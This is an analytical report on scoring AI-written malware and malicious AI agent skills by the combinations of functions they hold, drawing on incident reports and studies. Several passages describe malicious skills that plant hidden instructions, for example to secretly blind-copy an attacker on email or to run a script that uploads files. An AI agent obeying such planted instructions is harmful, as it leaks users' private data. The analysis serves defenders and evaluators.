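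Samples collected in the wild show what attackers released, including combinations that no researcher thought to request. They are the better evidence about current attacks, as long as the evaluator can separate campaigns and allow for what the scanners missed. The author and the request are usually unknown, so these samples reveal little about what AI models tend to write. The collection also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how often someone tried to combine functions and gave up.

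The choice of harmless controls can also skew a comparison. MalSkillBench's 4,000 benign skills are the most downloaded on ClawHub, while its generated malicious skills reuse the names, descriptions and structure of skills on SkillsMP. The two groups' labels could therefore differ because of popularity or registry rather than harm. The unmodified SkillsMP skills would be closer controls for counting functions. If an extractor assigned three labels to the original skill and five to the malicious version, the difference of two would estimate what the attack added much better than the total of five.

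## Whether a combination is more dangerous than its parts

Evaluators count combinations because they expect a program with several harmful functions to be more dangerous than a program with one.

1. Serious harm usually takes several steps, such as finding passwords, copying them and sending them to the attacker.
2. One artifact that supplies several of these steps saves its user skill and time.
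3. Combinations of functions therefore predict harm better than single functions do.

The conclusion follows only with two further assumptions. The first is that attackers lack a working tool for some steps, since someone who already has a good tool for each step gains little from a program that combines them. The second is that people use the combined programs, because a program that never leaves its author's computer harms nobody.

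### Where the argument comes from

The best-known source for the first premise is Lockheed Martin's kill chain. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven phases. The attacker researches a target, builds a harmful file, delivers it, exploits a weakness to run it, installs a backdoor, opens a channel to a server, and only then pursues the original objective, such as stealing data. The attacker needs every phase, so blocking any one of them stops the attack.

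The kill chain of Hutchins and colleagues describes whole intrusions by well-resourced groups. The first three of its seven phases happen before anything runs on the victim's computer, and few programs carry out all of the other four. The malware in these intrusions also tends to need a person to operate it once the command-and-control channel is open, so the operator connects the steps. The kill chain therefore supports the claim that harm takes several steps, but gives no particular reason to expect all the steps in one file.

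In 2009, William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel applied similar reasoning to single programs. Their system, Kirin, checked the permissions an Android app requested at installation against a short list of dangerous combinations. One rule rejected any app that could read the phone's state, record audio and use the internet, because such an app could detect a call, record it and send the recording elsewhere. Many ordinary apps need one or two of those permissions. Kirin flagged ten of 311 popular apps, of which five had dangerous functions and five made requests that were reasonable for their purpose.

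*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an AI agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, all at once. Language models cannot reliably separate their user's instructions from those a stranger has planted in a web page or an email. A stranger could therefore email an agent and ask it to forward the user's password-reset messages. This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

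Meta turned the warning into a limit called the Agents Rule of Two. Until researchers can reliably detect planted instructions, an agent should meet at most two of three conditions in a session: process untrustworthy inputs, be able to reach sensitive systems or private data, and be able to change things or communicate externally. The limit reduces the worst risks but does not make every pair safe. For example, an agent that reads untrusted content and can delete files could do a lot of damage without seeing any private data.

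The trifecta and the Rule of Two concern what an agent may do, while this report is about what a generated program contains. An honest developer can build an agent with all three properties, and attackers may never exploit it. Kirin's rules also concern permissions, which an app may hold without using. These rules make it plausible that some abilities are much more dangerous together than apart. But they name particular sets of two or three abilities, and none implies that a longer list of functions is more dangerous.

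### Functions that are present, that run and that connect

A function is present if the artifact contains code or instructions for it, and it runs if the artifact performs it in a test or a real attack. Two functions form a chain if one uses the other's result, so a program can run both without chaining them.

Slopoly is a small script that does less than its comments and function names suggest. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* reports that the company's investigators found it in early 2026 on a server that a criminal group had broken into. They think a language model probably wrote it, partly because of its extensive comments and neatly named variables. One comment calls the script a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", but polymorphic malware rewrites its own code, which Slopoly cannot do. The script also contains a function named Jitter that it never uses.

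An evaluator who trusted the comments in Slopoly's code would count polymorphism as a capability, and one who listed every function would include Jitter, but neither would be recorded by watching the script run. The few functions that do run work together. Slopoly sends basic information about the computer to a server, asks the server for a new command every 50 seconds, runs whatever command it receives and returns the output. It can also come back after a restart, but IBM attributes that to a scheduled task set up by a separate builder program, which the investigators never recovered. Whether Slopoly has persistence therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts the builder as part of it.

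A plain list also understates what such a script can do. Running any command the operator sends counts as one function, but it lets the operator do many things that are not written in the code.

In Liu and colleagues' study of 157 malicious agent skills, the more advanced skills were more likely to both harvest credentials and send data out. The study calls this combination a chain and reports it in 3.8% of basic skills, 39.3% of intermediate ones and 90.0% of advanced ones. The three groups contain 25, 122 and 10 skills, so the percentages correspond to about one, 48 and nine skills. These add up to 58, which is exactly the number of skills labelled with both functions. The figures therefore count all skills that have both functions, whether or not they send out the credentials they steal.

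The researchers identified chains by selecting pairs of patterns that often occur together, checking that the order made sense for an attack, and testing the association statistically. None of these steps traces a password from one function to the next.

Much of the rise also comes from how the levels are defined, since a basic skill has only one or two of the 13 patterns and an advanced skill has at least five. If patterns were selected at random, a skill with two would contain a given pair 1.3% of the time and a skill with five would contain it 12.8% of the time, a tenfold rise without any chain. The reported rise for a set of three patterns is even steeper, from 0% to 27.0% to 80.0%, but the 0% follows from the definition because a basic skill cannot have three patterns. The 90% is also imprecise because there are only ten advanced skills, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about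 55% to nearly 100%.

The fake credentials in the sandbox could have provided better evidence. If a skill sends one of them to an outside server, the theft and the sending are clearly connected. Liu and colleagues don't report how many skills did this, but they write that they confirmed a skill with the harvesting pattern as malicious only after seeing it send credentials out. Read literally, this means all 101 skills with that pattern are connected chains. But at least 34 of the 101 have no label for any kind of exfiltration, so either the labels or the description of the procedure must be incomplete. The true number of chains could be higher or lower than 58.

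The three standards can give very different joint rates. Suppose that 40 of 100 programs contain code for stealing passwords and code for sending data, 28 do both when they run, and 12 send out the passwords they have stolen. The joint rate is then 40%, 28% or 12%, depending on the standard. The 12% figure best fits an argument about automatic attacks. If a person will operate the program by hand, the 28% figure matters too, because the operator can save the stolen passwords and send them with the next command.

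### Whether serious harm takes several steps

Some harm needs only one function. A program that erases a company's files does its full damage when it runs, without password theft, exfiltration or persistence. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) links to a summary of GigaWiper, a Windows backdoor that Microsoft found was assembled from older tools. Its operators choose from numbered commands. Three of these are meant to destroy the system, and an operator who has used one successfully has little need for the other two.

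GigaWiper's destructive commands are alternatives, any one of which can do damage, while finding, stealing and sending passwords are steps that must all work. If each function works 80% of the time, independently of the others, three necessary steps all work 51% of the time, while at least one of three alternatives works 99% of the time. An added step lets an attack do more but makes it more likely to fail, whereas an added alternative makes the same attack more reliable. Counting functions doesn't capture this difference in risk, because either addition raises the count by one.

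Agent skills can need to contain even less, because they can use abilities the agent already has. Liu and colleagues describe an email skill that tells the agent to blind-copy the attacker on emails with several recipients, without asking or telling the user. The agent can already read and send the user's mail, so this one instruction completes Willison's trifecta without the skill having to break into the mailbox or contact a server. The researchers list four techniques for this skill (overriding instructions, coercive language, secrecy and silent operation), but all four are ways of getting the agent to obey quietly, and the only harm to the user is the leaked email.

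Another skill in the collection copies a legitimate skill for making presentations almost exactly. The attacker added three lines that tell the agent to run a supposed backup script, which uploads the user's files. A short list of either skill's functions would be a poor guide to what its users could lose.

Even these attacks take several steps, as a defender of the first premise could point out. The wiper's operator has to get into the network first, and a user has to install the email skill. The word "usually" in the premise also allows for exceptions. But these extra steps happen outside the artifact. If getting in, persuading the user and using the agent's permissions all count as steps, then the first premise holds for nearly every attack, and an evaluator can learn less from the number of functions inside the program about whether the attack is complete.

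### What a combined program saves its user

The clearest evidence that AI can save an attacker time is VoidLink, the large malware framework from the introduction. Check Point Research recovered planning documents that divided at least 20 weeks of work among three teams, which apparently never existed. But a test record from 4 December 2025, about a week after the project began, shows that the framework already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. When the investigators gave the recovered specifications to a model in the same programming environment, it produced code that resembled the original.

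Comparing the scheduled 20 weeks with the actual one week exaggerates the saving, because an AI model also wrote the schedule and nobody knows how long real teams would have taken. VoidLink is also weaker evidence about skill than about time, because its developer gave the model a small existing codebase and organised the work carefully. Check Point Research credits the result to deep security knowledge and a disciplined way of working, and contrasts it with the much cruder efforts common on criminal forums. It adds that the most capable users of AI leave few traces on those forums, so VoidLink may be less exceptional than it looks.

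The ransomware strain FunkSec is closer to the case the second premise describes. Check Point Research links it to inexperienced attackers, and several research groups think a language model wrote part of it. According to *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, FunkSec holds files to ransom, disables the Windows antivirus, deletes the system's backup copies and replaces the desktop wallpaper with a ransom note. Unit 42 found seven versions from six days in January 2025 and takes this pace as a sign of AI assistance. The sign is fairly weak, since a programmer can change a few lines and recompile seven times in six days without help. Still, FunkSec suggests that people with limited skill can obtain a program with several working functions.

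These examples show what attackers gain when AI writes their code, but not what they gain from having the functions in one artifact, which the second premise depends on. A model that can write four functions into one program can presumably write four separate programs, which would save the user nearly as much time. The advantage of the combined program is that the user doesn't have to make the parts work together.

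An attacker with other tools may not need that. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* reconstructs a June 2026 intrusion in which someone used stolen credentials to log in to a Windows server and, within minutes, ran an AI-written script. The script mapped the organisation's Active Directory, the system that Windows networks use to manage users and computers. It had five ways of finding the network's main server, one of which still contained a placeholder name. It then listed users, computers, groups and links to other networks, saved the results to files, wrote a web page summarising them and compressed the folder.

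This script did one job, though an extractor could reasonably give it half a dozen discovery labels. The attacker used other tools for the rest of the attack. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in s5cmd, a legitimate program for moving files to and from Amazon's cloud storage, and then SharpShares, a known tool for finding shared folders. Huntress notes that AI had not changed the underlying pattern of the attack, and ready-made tools for mapping Active Directory have existed for years.

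Slopoly was also one of several tools the attackers used. They got in by tricking a user into pasting a command, which installed a backdoor called NodeSnake and later a more capable one called InterlockRAT. They added Slopoly only in the later stages, and IBM suspects they were trying it out. It gave them access to one server for more than a week, but investigators could not recover the commands they ran through it. The attack might well have gone the same way without Slopoly.

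Attackers sometimes deliberately divide the work between artifacts. Liu and colleagues found two complementary skills from the same publisher, one that removes traces and sends out evidence and another that hides from defences. An evaluator who judged each skill separately would see only some of the combined functions in each.

A simple model shows when combining capabilities should matter. Suppose an attack takes three steps and a program supplies k of them. If the attacker has an independent probability q of getting each missing step elsewhere, they complete the attack with probability q^(3 − k). The table uses invented values of q, 20% for a novice and 95% for an experienced attacker.

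| Steps the program supplies | Novice completes the attack | Experienced attacker completes the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 86% |
| One | 4% | 90% |
| Two | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

The novice is 25 times as likely to succeed with a three-step program as with a one-step program, but the experienced attacker is only about 1.1 times as likely. Set B from the opening example, with its 25 four-function programs, would therefore be much more dangerous than Set A if novices used it, but only slightly more dangerous if a group like the one that used Slopoly did.

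The steps may also differ in difficulty. Suppose a novice succeeds at finding files 90% of the time and at sending data 90% of the time, but at stealing stored passwords only 20% of the time. With no help, the novice completes all three steps in 16% of attempts. A program that both finds files and sends data raises this to 20%, while a program that only steals passwords raises it to 81%. The single function helps far more than the combination because it performs the step at which the novice usually fails.

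For many criminals, the hardest step may lie outside the code. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, the interviewer suggests that attackers were rarely short of code and were held back more by access, infrastructure and turning stolen goods into money. Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security answers that AI mainly lets criminals work on a larger scale, with advertising-fraud campaigns growing from tens of apps to hundreds. A study of functions per app would miss this growth if each app did no more than the old ones.

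If the chance of getting into the network were 10%, every figure in the model's table would fall to a tenth. The novice with the complete program would still be 25 times as likely to succeed as the novice with the one-step program, but would fail nine times out of ten. The second premise therefore seems sound for unskilled users who already have access, and weak for skilled users. FunkSec is the only case here that fits the first group at all well.

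### Whether combinations predict harm

Legitimate backup programs and remote-support tools combine functions too. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 605 skills behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious. Most of these were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs that companies use to test their own defences.

They nevertheless argue that pairing credential harvesting with external transmission reveals an intent that neither function shows alone. This may well be right, but their statistical test cannot support it, because it compared malicious skills only with other malicious skills. To show that the pair reveals intent, they would need to know how often it appears in harmless skills.

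An invented example shows roughly how much looking for a pair of capabilities might help. Suppose that 0.16% of the programs in a collection are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed among all the skills they collected. Suppose also that 90% of malicious programs and 20% of harmless ones send data out, and that 60% of malicious programs and 2% of harmless ones both read stored passwords and send data out.

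| Evidence | Share malicious, if 0.16% of the collection is | Share malicious, if half of the collection is |
|---|---|---|
| Program sends data out | 0.7% | 82% |
| Program reads passwords and sends data out | 4.6% | 97% |

In the first collection, the combination is more than six times as good a sign of malice as the single function, yet over 95% of the programs that have it are harmless. A combination can therefore be worth looking for even when it is poor grounds for calling a program malicious. The advantage also depends on which functions the evaluator pairs. If harmless programs that read stored passwords nearly always send data too, as a password manager that syncs between devices does, the label for sending data adds almost no information.

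Distinguishing malicious programs from harmless ones is a different task from predicting which malicious programs will do the most damage. Damage may depend more on how a program is deployed than on what it contains. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them (3.0%) on customers' computers. The others were mostly demonstrations by researchers, samples that organisations used to test their own security products, and ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Some of the demonstrations are complete ransomware systems that would score highly on any count of functions, although they were never meant to hurt anyone and nobody could collect money sent to their payment address.

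The most widespread of the 12 samples, a fake recipe application, reached more than 50 organisations. It carried a backdoor, but it presumably spread so far because of its disguise and a digital signature that made it look trustworthy. Sophos, another security company, reviewed its casework from July 2025 to June 2026 and found 34 cases that really involved AI. Nearly all of them were fake versions of AI websites and software, which again suggests that a convincing way of reaching victims matters a great deal.

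There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the figure of 12 in 405. Unit 42 published it in August 2026, but the records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025. They end before the development of VoidLink, the attack with Slopoly and the intrusion that Huntress investigated, and AI systems have become much better at programming since then. The records also cover only computers running Palo Alto Networks' software. The company sells the products that it says blocked every sample, so it has an interest in presenting AI-written malware as something those products can handle.

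The researchers included any sample with AI in its code, delivery or branding, even programs that only had "ChatGPT" in their file names, so the 405 samples are not limited to AI-written programs. One of the 12 samples was included because it arrived alongside AI-themed lures. Seven of the others are versions of FunkSec. The 12 samples represent five malware families, and FunkSec is the only one whose code Unit 42 describes as partly written by a language model.

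The survey also leaves open whether content influences deployment. Attackers may be more willing to use programs that combine several functions, in which case combinations would predict harm because they are deployed more often. FunkSec fits this explanation. But Unit 42 doesn't count the functions in the 393 samples that never reached a customer, so its figures don't show whether those samples had fewer than the ones that did.

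### Four ways to score a program

To rank programs by risk, an evaluator has to turn their labels into a score. The next table applies four scores to two invented programs. The first has eight discovery labels and no others, much like the script in the Huntress case. The second finds password files, steals the passwords and sends them to the attacker, with each step using the result of the one before. The table also includes a third program, which only destroys data, for comparison.

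| Score | Eight discovery labels | Three connected steps | Destroys data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Severity-weighted sum | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Contains a complete chain | No | Yes | Yes, with one step |
| Steps still missing | 2, for password theft | 0, for password theft | 0, for destruction |

The plain count probably ranks the programs backwards. It raises the first program's score because that program collects information in eight ways, and the total would change with a different catalogue.

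The weighted sum gives low, medium, high and critical functions 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Liu and colleagues rate searching for files as medium, sending data out as high and harvesting credentials as critical. In the table, all discovery labels count as medium and the destruction of data counts as critical. The first program still ranks first with these weights, because eight medium functions score more than one critical function and two lesser ones. If each level were worth three times the level below (1, 3, 9 and 27 points), the totals would be 24, 39 and 27, and the first program would rank last. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of weights, which no evidence supports.

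Using the average severity instead of the sum creates a different problem. Liu and colleagues found that 71.4% of the harmful features in basic skills are high or critical, compared with 60.3% in advanced skills, and they conclude that the most severe attacks are the simplest. But the average number of features rises from 2.80 to 7.30, so by these figures an advanced skill has about 4.4 high or critical features and a basic skill has two. The advanced skills look milder only because they contain more minor features as well. (The percentages may also contain an error, since the paper gives 71.8% for the whole collection, which is higher than its figure for any of the three levels.)

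Another option is to rate a program by its most severe function, as the same researchers do for skills. This rates the second and third programs critical and the first medium. The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't account for how functions combine. A program that steals passwords and never sends them anywhere would get the same rating as the second program.

Fixed weights also don't account for where a program runs. A function that reads saved passwords matters more on a system administrator's computer than on an empty test machine. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* lists a method called Cyber COBRA that rates the findings of security tests by the circumstances in which testers find them. An evaluator of AI-written programs rarely knows where a program will run, but could at least state which setting they assumed when choosing the weights.

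Checking for a complete chain comes closest to the first premise of the argument. It does not score the discovery program higher for its long list, and it can count a single destructive function as an attack in itself. However, the evaluator has to specify in advance which chains count, and a legitimate backup program may contain one of them. The result is also sensitive to labelling mistakes, because an extractor that misses a single step will record no chain.

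An overlooked function matters less when the evaluator counts missing steps, because it changes the score by one instead of changing a yes to a no. Counting also requires the evaluator to specify the attacker's goal. The score is the number of steps the attack requires that neither the program nor the attacker's other tools supply. For password theft by someone with no other tools, the first program lacks two steps and the second lacks none. If the goal were to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, both programs would get the same score, because both could find the files and neither could encrypt them.

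The set T is the hardest part to fill in, and it can change the result completely. An attacker who already had a password stealer and s5cmd would have everything they needed with either program, and might well prefer the first because it maps the network thoroughly. An evaluator can report two scores, one for a user with no other tools and one for a user with common free ones. A large difference between the scores would identify the programs that matter mainly because they help novices.

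Choosing between these scores, or setting their weights, would require records of how much damage programs with different functions have done, which the studies and incident reports above don't contain. Liu and colleagues assigned severity levels by type of behaviour and did not measure any victim's losses. Unit 42 recorded where samples turned up, and its products had stopped the ones that reached customers. In the Slopoly case, the attackers had access to a real victim's server, but IBM could not establish what they did with the script.
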